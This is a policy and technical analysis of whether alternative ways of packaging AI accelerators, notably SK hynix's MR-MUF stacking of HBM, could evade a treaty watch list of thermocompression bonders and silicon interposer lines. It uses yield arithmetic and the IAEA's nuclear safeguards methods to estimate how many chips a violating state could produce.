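# Alternative Chip-Packaging Routes and Whether They Escape Equipment Monitoring

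## What packaging-based monitoring would watch

An AI accelerator is a package containing a processor built for training or running AI models and the memory that supplies its data. Packaging is the late stage of manufacture in which a company joins finished dies (single pieces of silicon circuitry) to one another and mounts them on a small board that fits into a server. The processor and the memory usually come from different factories, so a company has to bring them together to make an accelerator.

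*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that would confine all large groups of accelerators to declared sites and track new accelerators from the factory to those sites. Inspectors could do part of this by registering the machines that packaging depends on and tracking them from owner to owner. Whether this would work depends on whether a state could assemble usable accelerators by some other method, with unregistered machines.

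### Why memory sits beside the processor

A processor can only work on data that has reached it, so a fast accelerator needs fast memory. Nvidia's H100, which Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing capacity, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. If it used each number it fetched from memory for only one multiplication and one addition, the memory would have to deliver 989 terabytes a second. Programmers avoid this by arranging the work so that each fetched number is used in many calculations. But even at 300 multiplications and 300 additions per fetch, the memory must supply about 3.3 terabytes a second, and any shortfall leaves the processor idle.

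William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a guest commentary on export policy. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says that no company spending billions of dollars on a data centre can tolerate processors that are idle 90 percent of the time.

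In an ordinary computer, the memory chips (DRAM, or dynamic random access memory) sit elsewhere on the circuit board and connect to the processor through fairly narrow channels. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a memory maker stacks several DRAM dies on a base die and links them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper connections that run through the thinned silicon. The stack sits directly beside the processor, where there is room for many more parallel channels and moving data takes less power.

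SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip in December 2013. AMD used HBM in a gaming processor in 2015, and Nvidia followed in 2016 with the Tesla P100, a data-centre product. AI Frontiers reports that every major maker of AI chips now uses HBM, and it makes up about half of an accelerator's production cost.

### The reference route

In the reference route, the usual way of building an accelerator, a memory maker stacks the HBM with a particular kind of bonding machine, and a packaging company joins the stacks to a processor on a thin slab of silicon. A substitute route is any other way of assembling a usable accelerator.

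Production begins with two sets of wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory (a "fab") prints many dies at once. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, prints around 90 percent of the most advanced processor dies, according to Scher and colleagues. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the DRAM wafers for HBM, with 97 percent of production by AI Frontiers' count.

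The memory maker then has to get signals through each die. An etching machine cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon, other machines fill the holes with copper, and a grinder thins the wafer from the back. Grinding leaves the thickness slightly uneven, so a second etching machine does what engineers call the reveal etch, which removes the last of the silicon covering the copper, corrects for the unevenness and stops once the copper is exposed.

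Both etchers are specialised enough for governments to single them out. The main US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), applies to machines that cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2 percent non-uniformity. The bureau chose the depth ratio to distinguish advanced packaging from older products that also contain TSVs. Speed and evenness affect throughput and yield, the share of units started that end up working.

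Stacking comes next. A thermocompression bonder (TC bonder) picks up one die, aligns it over the die below and presses it down while heating it, so that tiny solder bumps melt and join. In the reference route a non-conductive film between the dies softens at the same time and fills the gaps around the bumps, hence the abbreviation TC-NCF. The bonder repeats this for every layer. (Mass reflow with molded underfill, or MR-MUF, is a rival process in which an oven melts the joints together and molding compound fills the gaps.)

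Stacking is hard because each added die is another chance of failure. If each die had, for illustration, a 99 percent success rate, a stack of twelve would work about 89 percent of the time (0.99 to the twelfth power). A package with eight such stacks would work only 38 percent of the time if manufacturers mounted the stacks without testing them, even with no faults in the processor or the wiring. Manufacturers therefore test at every stage and insist on known-good dies, meaning dies that have passed a test before assembly.

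Few companies build bonders that can do this in volume. The market-research firm TrendForce relays a report that South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor holds 90 percent of the market for TC bonders used on HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory. In *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, Eitan promotes a rival process from his own company, ASMPT. The only Chinese contender TrendForce mentions, PrecisioNext, has yet to prove its machines in mass production.

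The market also appears to be small. MarketPublishers, a seller of market reports, estimates that 152 TC bonders for HBM were sold in 2024, at about $1.2 million each. Such estimates deserve caution, but if this one is roughly right, the market is worth under $200 million a year. A market that size would not attract many competitors, and inspectors could plausibly keep track of a few hundred individual machines. They would probably have to register some machines already in use, since TrendForce also cites reports of rising demand for Hanmi's tools among Chinese memory makers.

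Meanwhile, a fab makes the interposer, the thin wiring layer that lies between the dies and the board underneath. In CoWoS-S, TSMC's version of the reference route, the interposer is silicon. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 paper by Hu, Liang and other TSMC engineers, describes how the fab builds several layers of copper wiring into a silicon wafer, along with TSVs and deep trench capacitors that steady the power supply. The finest wires are less than a micrometre wide, which is coarse compared with the circuitry of a modern processor, so an interposer fab does not need the most advanced lithography machines.

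It does need control over a very large area. A lithography scanner exposes a field of about 830 square millimetres, while the largest CoWoS-S interposers, which carry three processor dies and eight HBM stacks, cover about 2,500. TSMC makes them by exposing four masks side by side and stitching the patterns together at the edges. Hu and colleagues warn that using more than four masks would greatly reduce throughput and that errors at the seams are hard to control. Yield is also a concern at this size, since one defect can ruin the whole interposer. The problem was serious enough that TSMC developed CoWoS-L, which instead sets small pieces of silicon into a molded interposer.

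Large interposers also use up wafers quickly. A 300-millimetre wafer has enough area for at most 28 interposers of 2,500 square millimetres. A million accelerators with one such interposer each would therefore take more than 35,000 wafers, even if every interposer worked.

A packaging line joins known-good processor dies and HBM stacks side by side to the interposer wafer through microbumps, which are solder contacts spaced 30 to 60 micrometres apart. On a square grid, that spacing gives about 280 to 1,100 contacts per square millimetre. The line then cuts the wafer into modules and attaches each one to a package substrate, the laminated board that connects the dies to the server's circuit board. The process is named after this sequence: chip on wafer on substrate (CoWoS).

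The last step is a test of the whole package. Failure is expensive because it wastes good memory along with the faulty part. AI Frontiers assumes that 7 in 10 packaged accelerators work when it estimates China's possible output, but it calls its estimates highly uncertain.

This route needs rare machines mainly for the TSVs, the die-by-die bonding and the large interposer. Cutting wafers, attaching substrates and testing packages are routine for companies that handle all kinds of chips. Experience with the unusual steps is also scarce. A company that buys a good bonder still has to learn to make many joins in a row without a bad one, and buyers of expensive processors have little reason to let a newcomer learn on their parts.

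### What verification proposals claim about packaging

Proposals to track chips through their supply chain predate the draft treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred this approach to searching for secret data centres. They argued that a developer could spread a training run across many smaller sites, whereas the supply chain is narrow and can be monitored.

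The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make this preference law. It defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as anything used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, and explicitly includes advanced-packaging equipment. A complete list would go into an annex, which does not exist yet. Under Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of HBM and processor fabrication, then of testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop at any facility the body could not monitor.

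Manufacturing equipment would face tighter rules than chips. Chips could move between member states with a presumption of approval, but a sale of equipment would need consensus in an Executive Council that would at first consist only of the United States and China. The rules differ because a chip stays useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing for many. Without the tighter rule, a country might join, build up a supply chain and then leave.

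Scher and colleagues think all this is feasible because so few firms are involved. They expect a hidden copy of the supply chain to be hard to build, though they concede that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. They also expect inspectors to recognise today's AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity. That is reasonable for present products, but an accelerator with another kind of memory would lack this sign. The treaty would still cover it, because the definition of an AI chip depends on what the chip is for, not how it is assembled.

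Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put more weight on packaging. They compare eight proposals and ask where enforcement would fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. They judge that tracking would be enough today for newly made chips. They first cite TSMC's dominance in CoWoS, to which they see "no current alternative at comparable scale or yield". They then cite the three HBM makers, TSMC's hold on advanced processor dies, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. They reason that with so few facilities, governments could halt production altogether if necessary.

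Neither proposal examines whether substitute routes would undermine that confidence. Article VI and its notes contain no analysis of other ways to package an accelerator, and Koopmanschap and Barten offer only the remark about scale and yield.

That remark sets a commercial standard that a treaty violator might not have to meet. A state building a secret stock of accelerators can accept lower volume and yield than a company that has to make money selling them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. A thousand H100s running at the same efficiency would take about twelve days, and making a thousand accelerators does not require TSMC's output. A substitute route might therefore matter even though no rival matches TSMC's scale.

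### Export controls and a hypothetical watch list

No treaty tracks packaging machines. The closest existing practice is export control, in which a government decides who may buy a product or tool but does not normally keep inspectors on site after the sale.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, extended its rules to HBM and some of the machines used to make it. Exporters now needed a licence to send HBM to China and a group of other countries if its bandwidth exceeded 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, as every stack then in production did. The rule made an exception for slower HBM, with an upper limit of 3.3 (which CSIS gives as the threshold for needing a licence). Under the exception, a company based in the United States or an allied country could ship stacks straight to a packaging site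 if the designer of the finished chip had bought them directly. If the site did not belong to a US or allied company, the exporter had to take the finished packages back and count the stacks inside. If the discrepancy was more than 1 percent, the exporter had to halt further business until it explained the difference, and report to the bureau if it still had no explanation after 60 days. The rule also covered the TSV and reveal etchers. It did not cover equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies without solder bumps, and AI Frontiers counts this omission among the rule's important gaps.

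The stack count is the part of the system that most resembles treaty inspection. It is a simple material balance, which checks that the items received equal the total shipped, scrapped and in stock. The rest of the system depends heavily on what exporters know about their customers. CSIS notes that the bureau has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, and its industry sources described networks of shell companies through which Chinese firms kept buying US equipment. A licence decision at the point of sale cannot show where a machine is two years later, so someone has to check in person.

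Suppose an agreement created a packaging watch list with two entries, TC bonders and silicon interposer lines. Inspectors would register every machine on the list as a tracked tool and follow it through sale, relocation and scrapping. TC bonders suit this treatment because each is a single machine with a recognisable job, and there are few makers to report deliveries. An interposer line is harder to define. It consists of scanners, etchers, and copper-plating and polishing machines, most of which have other uses. It matters to inspectors only when the machines together can produce silicon wafers with TSVs and dense wiring over a large enough area. Inspectors would therefore have to register the line as a facility and keep a list of its machines.

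This watch list is much narrower than the one Scher and colleagues propose, which also covers memory and processor fabs. Under their proposal, a state that evaded the packaging monitoring could still encounter inspectors at those fabs. The packaging list includes TSV etchers only when they are part of an interposer line, because manufacturers of older kinds of chip also use TSVs. It excludes the solder ovens, molding presses and die-placement machines used in ordinary assembly plants.

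## How to test whether a substitute route defeats the monitoring

A substitute route would defeat the packaging watch list if a state could use it to build enough usable accelerators without either a TC bonder or a silicon interposer line. Replacing only one of them may achieve little. A company that mounts its processors on something other than silicon still needs HBM, and if TC bonders stacked that HBM, inspectors still have machines to track. An analyst therefore has to examine the whole path from finished wafers to working accelerators.

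### Acquisition path analysis

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states are not using them to make weapons. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes its planning method, acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the technically plausible ways a particular state could obtain material for a bomb. They break each path into steps and set an objective for detecting each step.

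Suppose a state has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract the resulting plutonium at another secret site. Inspectors would have four steps to detect, and if they missed one they could still detect the others. The analysts do not judge whether the state intends to do this.

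The IAEA turned to this approach partly because of its experience with checklists. Since the 1980s it had specified what inspectors should do at each type of facility but not what they were trying to detect, and inspectors came to focus on completing the listed activities. A packaging watch list could go wrong in the same way if inspectors accounted for every TC bonder in a country but overlooked accelerators made without one.

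The IAEA had tailored inspection plans for 133 states by the end of 2022, according to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps the agency's analysts set a performance target for detecting each step and work out the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections.

In states that have put all their nuclear material under safeguards, inspectors look for missing material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared sites. The packaging equivalents would be HBM stacks missing from a declared store, extra batches on a declared line, and an undeclared line. A substitute route matters most for an undeclared line, though a state with diverted HBM might also want one to join the stacks to processors.

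### Questions for each route

For packaging, the analysis comes down to six questions:

1. Which tracked tools does the route remove?
2. Which tracked tools does it keep?
3. Which new scarce tools or materials does it need?
4. How much bandwidth and yield does it lose?
5. How long would it take to reach volume?
6. What could inspectors still see?

If a route swaps one rare machine for another, inspectors can add the new machine to the list. A route that needs only machines found in every assembly plant is harder to monitor, because registering all of them would overwhelm the inspectors.

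Losing bandwidth slows some programs more than others. A program that needs all of an H100's bandwidth would run at about a third of the speed on an accelerator with a third of that bandwidth, unless programmers could use each fetched number three times as often. An analyst should therefore convert a route's output into H100-equivalents for a particular kind of work before comparing it with a treaty limit.

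Time to volume is the hardest to estimate. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates collected in *Methodology*, by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI. TSMC achieved this roughly fivefold increase when it already knew the process and had customers waiting. A newcomer might take much longer, but nobody can say how much. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the nuclear methods and found that estimates of how long a path takes can be very uncertain and open to bias. An estimate of ten years is therefore a poor reason to leave a route unmonitored.

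*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests measures at fabs and their suppliers, such as accounting for chip-making machines, monitoring purchases and watching what passes through a plant's gates. Many of these would still work with any packaging method, since every route starts with dies from a fab. How often inspectors visit also matters. Epoch AI estimates that 6 to 10 weeks pass between the start of CoWoS packaging and the sale of the finished accelerator. If a substitute route took about as long, inspectors who visited every three months could miss an entire batch.

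### Iraq's calutrons

An analyst might be tempted to drop a route because no modern company would choose it. Western governments made this mistake with Iraq.

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and a uranium bomb needs a high concentration of the rarer uranium-235. In electromagnetic isotope separation, a machine called a calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 ions more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different places. The United States used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and stopped enriching uranium with them soon after the Second World War. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* says that neither the United States nor Russia believed any country would go back to such "obsolete" technology.

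Iraq began work on calutrons in 1982. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who uncovered the project, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that all the necessary materials and components were uncontrolled and available to any research laboratory. The Iraqis started from unclassified American data and added modern computer controls. Outside experts had judged calutrons by their performance in the 1940s and hadn't allowed for such improvements.

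Existing controls also influenced Iraq's choice. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that export controls and refusals by suppliers severely hampered a third method, which used lasers. A packaging watch list would probably similarly make unlisted methods more attractive.

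The calutron plant at Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation and cost an estimated $2–3 billion. Intelligence agencies had assumed they would spot a project that large early on, but during the 1991 Gulf War they thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. UN inspectors worked out its purpose that summer with a defector's help, and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying away its equipment.

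Even so, Iraq had not made material for a bomb this way. Only 8 of the plant's planned 70 separators were running when the war began. Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 percent. The plant was designed to produce 15–30 kilograms a year, enriched to more than 90 percent. Davis and Kay thought the engineering was excellent but did not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 separators working as designed. It would have been a mistake to count Tarmiya as a bomb factory because a few separators worked, but Davis and Kay still call the failure to consider calutrons a major intelligence error.

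The comparison with packaging has limits, some of which favour inspectors. Calutrons replaced the hardest step in making bomb material, but a packaging substitute replaces only a late step in making accelerators. A state would still need advanced processor dies and memory, and the fabs that make those are much harder to replace than a packaging line. Accelerators from a substitute route may also be slower, whereas highly enriched uranium is equally useful however a state makes it.

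Other differences make the inspectors' job harder. Tarmiya needed its own substation, but a packaging line could sit in an ordinary factory that also does legitimate work. By 1991 calutrons had long been out of favour for enriching uranium, whereas many companies use the machines needed for substitute packaging. The IAEA also relies mainly on accounting for nuclear material, and the packaging watch list has no equivalent because it covers only equipment.

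The IAEA also has a benchmark, the "significant quantity", which is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of a bomb. Critics dispute the values, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains, but inspectors at least have a number to work with, while there is no accepted equivalent for accelerators.

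### How many accelerators matter

A laboratory can prove that a route works by building one good package, but a violator needs enough accelerators to do something the treaty forbids, and that number depends on the treaty.

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A thousand H100s could exceed the lowest limit, which Scher and colleagues propose, in about twelve days. At the same efficiency, they would need about 32 years to exceed the highest, so a violator in a hurry would want about 100,000 H100s, which could do it in four months. Better algorithms would reduce these numbers by letting developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing. A state that had hidden older chips before the treaty began would also need fewer new ones.

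A reasonable test is whether a route could supply 1,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents before other inspectors noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites and other methods would mostly find undisguised data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Below that size, detection gets much harder, and if a state is actively hiding its data centres, they do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Even a route that could make only a few thousand accelerators a year would matter under a strict treaty, because inspectors could not count on finding the chips later.

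### Yield arithmetic

Yield determines how many dies a route uses up for each accelerator that works. A memory stack of *n* layers has a yield of *yⁿ*, where *y* is the yield per layer. Small differences per layer grow quickly:

| Yield per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

*Adaptive 3D-IC TSV Fault Tolerance Structure Generation* (2018) breaks the layer yield down into the yields of the die, the bonding step and the TSVs. Die yield matters most when a maker bonds whole wafers together, because it cannot leave out the bad dies. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer were good, at most 28 percent of the stacks made from 12 wafers would work. A maker that places tested dies one by one avoids most of this loss.

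Bonding yield depends on the number of contacts. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several dies, calculates it by raising the yield of a single contact to the power of the number of contacts and multiplying the result by the chance of aligning every die correctly. With 100,000 contacts and one failure per million, about 90 percent of assemblies would have no bad contact. To reach 99 percent, the maker would have to cut failures to one in ten million. A substitute route with fewer, larger contacts might therefore have a better yield than the reference route, though it would lose bandwidth.

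For large pieces of silicon, the main concern is the area. If defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, a part with area *A* has *A·D* defects on average. The chance that it has none is

*Y* = exp(−*A·D*).

An 800-square-millimetre processor die (8 square centimetres) at 0.1 defects per square centimetre would have a yield of 45 percent. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) allows for this with the formula *Y* = (1 + *A·D*/*c*)⁻ᶜ, where a smaller *c* means more clustering. With *c* set to 3 for illustration, the yield rises to 49 percent. The simpler formula slightly underestimates yield but is good enough for comparing routes.

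A silicon interposer of 2,500 square millimetres is three times as large as that die. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only 8 percent of interposers would work, and at 0.01 the figure would be 78 percent. Cutting the interposer into ten pieces would help only if the maker tested the pieces before assembling them, so that a defect wasted one small piece instead of the whole interposer. Without that testing, the chance that all ten pieces were good would still be 78 percent at the lower defect density.

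When finished packages fail, Feng and Ma calculate the loss for each working package as the cost of its good dies times (1/*P* − 1), where *P* is the share of packages that survive assembly. At 90 percent, the loss is 11 percent of the value of the dies in working packages. At 50 percent, the maker wastes as many good dies as it ships. The loss also depends on the order of assembly. A company that builds the wiring first can test it before attaching any dies, while one that builds the wiring around dies already in place loses them if the wiring fails.

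### A worked package

Suppose a state wants 1,000 accelerators, each with two processor dies of 800 square millimetres, eight 12-layer HBM stacks and a 2,500-square-millimetre silicon interposer. Each package needs eleven successful joins, ten to attach the dies and stacks to the interposer and one to attach the interposer to the package substrate. The table compares an experienced manufacturer with a newcomer. The package design is also assumed, based loosely on current products.

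| | Experienced | Newcomer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die yield | 60% | 60% | Epoch AI's central assumption for Nvidia's B200 |
| Yield per memory layer | 99% | 95% | Assumed |
| Yield of a 12-layer stack | 89% | 54% | Calculated |
| Interposer defects per cm² | 0.01 | 0.02 | Assumed |
| Interposer yield | 78% | 61% | Calculated |
| Yield per join | 99% | 97% | Assumed |
| Package yield after eleven joins | 90% | 72% | Calculated |
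| Packages started | 1,117 | 1,398 | Calculated |
| Processor dies made | 3,723 | 4,660 | Calculated |
| DRAM dies used | 121,000 | 248,000 | Calculated |
| Interposers made | 1,434 | 2,305 | Calculated |

Both package yields fall within the 65–95 percent range that Epoch AI assumes for CoWoS-L. The calculation leaves out testing errors, which would make both columns worse. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) includes them in its yield model because some faulty dies pass as good. If tests caught 95 percent of the faulty processor dies (another assumption), about 3 percent of the dies that passed would still be faulty, and about 6 percent of packages would contain at least one faulty die.

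The newcomer uses twice as much DRAM and a quarter more processor dies, but still gets its 1,000 accelerators. Reported yields at CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, are a better guide to a real newcomer's starting yields.

Cost would probably not stop a state either. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the processor dies at about $900, and the memory costs about $2,900 at Epoch AI's central price. Even if only 30 percent of packages worked, each good one would use up about $12,600 of dies and memory, compared with reported B200 selling prices of $30,000–40,000. A state cut off from normal suppliers might pay far more for parts, but its bigger problem would be getting enough of them. The extra dies would also give inspectors at the fabs more to find if they kept a material balance.

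The newcomer would need little equipment to make a thousand accelerators. At 28 interposers per wafer, the most that would fit by area, it would need 83 interposer wafers, about a tenth of a percent of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. If a TC bonder took a full minute per die, another assumption, one machine running without a break could stack the newcomer's 248,000 DRAM dies in under six months. A register of TC bonders would therefore have to be almost complete to rule out a thousand accelerators, even if no substitute route existed. The register could miss a few machines and still rule out a hundred thousand accelerators, since the newcomer would need about 50 bonders to do that work in a year.

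## Stacking memory by mass reflow and molded underfill

Mass reflow with molded underfill (MR-MUF) appears to offer a way to make HBM without a TC bonder, because an oven melts the solder instead. SK hynix, the largest HBM supplier, has used it in production since 2019, and Nomura estimates that the company has almost half the market, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Reuters report. If MR-MUF really needed no TC bonders, the packaging watch list would already miss about half of the world's HBM.

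### Two ways to join a stack

Both methods start with thinned dies that already have their TSVs and differ only once stacking begins, so MR-MUF needs the same etchers and grinders as the reference route. The maker also adds bumps to both faces of the wafer and holds it on a temporary carrier during thinning, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a German report on an SK hynix conference talk.

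| Step | TC-NCF | MR-MUF |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the die | A film covers the bumps | A machine dips the bumps in flux, which strips oxide from the solder |
| Placing the die | A TC bonder aligns it and presses it down | A machine sets it on the die below |
| Melting the solder | The bonder heats each die under pressure | An oven melts all the joints in the stack together |
| Filling the gaps | The film softens and flows as the bonder presses | A press forces liquid molding compound between and around the dies |

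Ovens are fast but can bend thin dies. *High Performance Flip Chip Bonding Mechanism Study with LAB* (2020) gives a reflow time of 5 to 10 minutes, long enough for the die and the board beneath it to expand and bend. Some bumps then fail to touch their contacts, and others touch neighbouring bumps. SemiAnalysis explains that a TC bonder avoids most of this because it heats the die from above and uses pressure to keep the gap beneath it even. But it can bond only one die at a time.

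SK hynix used TC-NCF up to HBM2 and switched to MR-MUF for the next generation, HBM2E, mainly to get rid of heat. It also credits the process with tripling productivity. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 600 stacks with the footprint of the company's HBM3, and one pass through the oven can join them all. A badly set oven could also ruin all 600, whereas a bonder that misplaces a die ruins one stack.

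Samsung and Micron stayed with TC-NCF. Wang (2025), in *The TC Bonder Drama*, relays reports that Micron's film process needs more expensive equipment and that Samsung was redesigning its HBM3E because of poor yields, though Wang does not say that the film caused the poor yields. As one remedy, Samsung was considering working with Hanmi, another supplier of TC bonders.

### SK hynix's eight-layer experiment

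*A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, a detailed 2023 account of MR-MUF by Lee, Park and colleagues at SK hynix, describes stacking eight memory dies on a base logic die. Each memory die measured 10.5 by 9.5 millimetres. The gaps between dies were 15 micrometres high, and the finished stack was 720 micrometres tall.

The team dipped each memory die in flux and stacked it, without bonding pressure, on a wafer of base dies. When the stacks were complete, a single reflow melted all the joints. The team then molded the whole wafer, which filled the gaps and encased the stacks.

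Warpage was one of the main risks. A thinned die has different materials on its front and back, which pull against each other and make it curl. If two neighbouring dies curl differently, some bumps don't touch their contacts and never join. Lee and colleagues found these missed joints mainly at the bottom of the stack, between the base wafer and the first memory die, and at the top, where the last die was thicker than the rest. All the joints formed properly as long as the memory dies warped by no more than 20 micrometres in either direction at 220°C. This limit is demanding, since a thinned die 9 millimetres square can bow by up to 40 micrometres, according to *IFTLE 370 3D-ASIP Part 3*, Garrou's older report of a talk by an equipment maker.

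The team raised the limit to 30 micrometres by changing the order in which they mounted the dies. Dies from the same part of a wafer tend to warp alike, so their curvature adds up when they are stacked together. The team switched from what they call a vertical mounting order to a planar one, which apparently means mounting one layer across the whole wafer before starting the next. Each stack then contained dies from scattered parts of the wafer, so their shapes partly cancelled out.

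Filling the gaps was also difficult. As the molding compound flowed in, it pushed trapped air towards the centre of each die and left a void there. When the team molded the wafer face up, most dies had voids about 200 micrometres across. Molding it face down removed many of them, but some remained near the middle of the wafer, where the team had dispensed the compound. Dispensing it in a spiral or in several zigzag patterns still left voids. The team eliminated them by running the lines of compound over the centres of the dies.

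Lee and colleagues also compared three liquid resins for the compound, chose the one that bent the wafer least, and adjusted its mixture. The final version was 77 percent filler, with no particle larger than 3 micrometres.

Lee and colleagues mounted finished stacks on silicon interposers and organic substrates to imitate a real accelerator. These packages passed every reliability test, including 1,000 cycles between −55°C and 125°C and six weeks at 150°C. The experiment showed that one reflow can produce a durable eight-layer stack, but the team does not report what share of its stacks worked or which machine placed the dies.

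### Which stack runs cooler

HBM has to slow down when it gets too hot, so a packaging route that made it hotter would reduce performance. Lee and colleagues tested eight-layer stacks under the same conditions and found that the MR-MUF memory was 14°C cooler than the TC-NCF memory. They attribute the difference to the number of metal bumps, which carry heat out of the stack. With TC-NCF, the maker can add only so many bumps before the bonding force cracks the dies or the film stops flowing properly. MR-MUF has no such limit because it uses no pressure. SK hynix reports up to four times as many dummy bumps, which carry heat but no signals.

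Samsung engineers reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Chip Scale Review (2024) reproduces their simulations of joint thermal resistance, the temperature rise per watt of heat passing through the joint. MR-MUF had the highest resistance of the methods they compared, and TC-NCF's was 35 percent lower.

The two results can both be right, because SK hynix measured working stacks while Samsung simulated the joints. A stack whose joints have higher thermal resistance can still run cooler if it has enough of them. If each TC-NCF joint has 35 percent less resistance, an MR-MUF stack needs about 54 percent more joints to conduct heat equally well. Four times as many dummy bumps could easily make up the difference. This calculation ignores heat that passes through the film or the molding compound and assumes Samsung's figure is for a single joint.

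SK hynix's measurement is the better guide for an analyst because it comes from complete stacks, though the company was testing its own product. Neither result suggests that a state would lose much performance to heat by choosing MR-MUF.

### What TC bonders do on an MR-MUF line

The 2023 experiment might suggest that an MR-MUF line needs only a machine to place dies, an oven and a molding press. Yet SK hynix keeps buying TC bonders:

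- Hanmi developed TC bonders with SK hynix in 2017 and supplies them for its MR-MUF process, according to TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix Energizes Korea's TC Bonder* (2024), which also reports a contract worth about $108 million.
- In 2025 SK hynix agreed to buy 12 from Hanwha for 42 billion won, as TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025) relays.
- In November 2025 it ordered seven from ASMPT, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High amid Fluxless Bonding* (2026).
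- In June 2026 it placed another order with Hanmi, worth 44.2 billion won ($28.7 million). The Korea Herald's *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4* puts this at about 15 machines, for a new fab in Cheongju.

A company would not spend around $2 million apiece on machines its process did not need. The best clue to their purpose is SK hynix's move to 12 layers in 2023. To keep the stack the same height, the company had to make the memory dies 40 percent thinner. Bending stiffness is proportional to the cube of thickness, so these dies were about a fifth as stiff and warped more easily.

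SK hynix responded with what it calls Advanced MR-MUF. The company says each die gets a brief burst of high heat as it joins the stack. The heat fuses the bumps to thin pads on the die below, which hold the new die in place and stop it from warping. The rest of the MR-MUF process follows once the stack is complete.

The company does not name the machine that applies the heat, but placing a single die and heating it is what a TC bonder does. Engineers call this light first bond tacking. Garrou lists tacking a stack and then reflowing it among the established methods for stacked memory. Chip Scale Review (2023) describes a TC bonding process with flux that makers had qualified for volume production of HBM up to 12 layers. Flux fits MR-MUF better than TC-NCF, and the images come from ASMPT, an SK hynix supplier.

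Most likely, then, the TC bonder places and tacks each die, and the oven makes the final joints. This is an inference, and it is weaker for 8-layer stacks. Lee and colleagues mention no burst of heat, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes SK hynix's process simply as pick-and-place followed by one reflow. But TrendForce relays a report that TC bonders play a critical role in both 8-layer and 12-layer production.

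A bonder that only tacks the dies can handle more of them. The equipment maker quoted by Garrou claimed that tacking could raise a machine's output from 1,700 to 3,500 units an hour when building four-die stacks with film. Dipping dies in flux is slower, but the company thought a two-head machine could still exceed 1,000 an hour. These figures are probably optimistic because they come from a vendor, and modern stacks are harder to build.

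Even so, the minute per die assumed in the worked example of 1,000 accelerators now looks far too long. At 1,000 dies an hour, one machine could place the newcomer's 248,000 DRAM dies in about ten days. Three machines could place enough for 100,000 accelerators in a year, compared with about 50 machines under the earlier assumption. Even a fairly permissive treaty would therefore work only if inspectors missed very few bonders.

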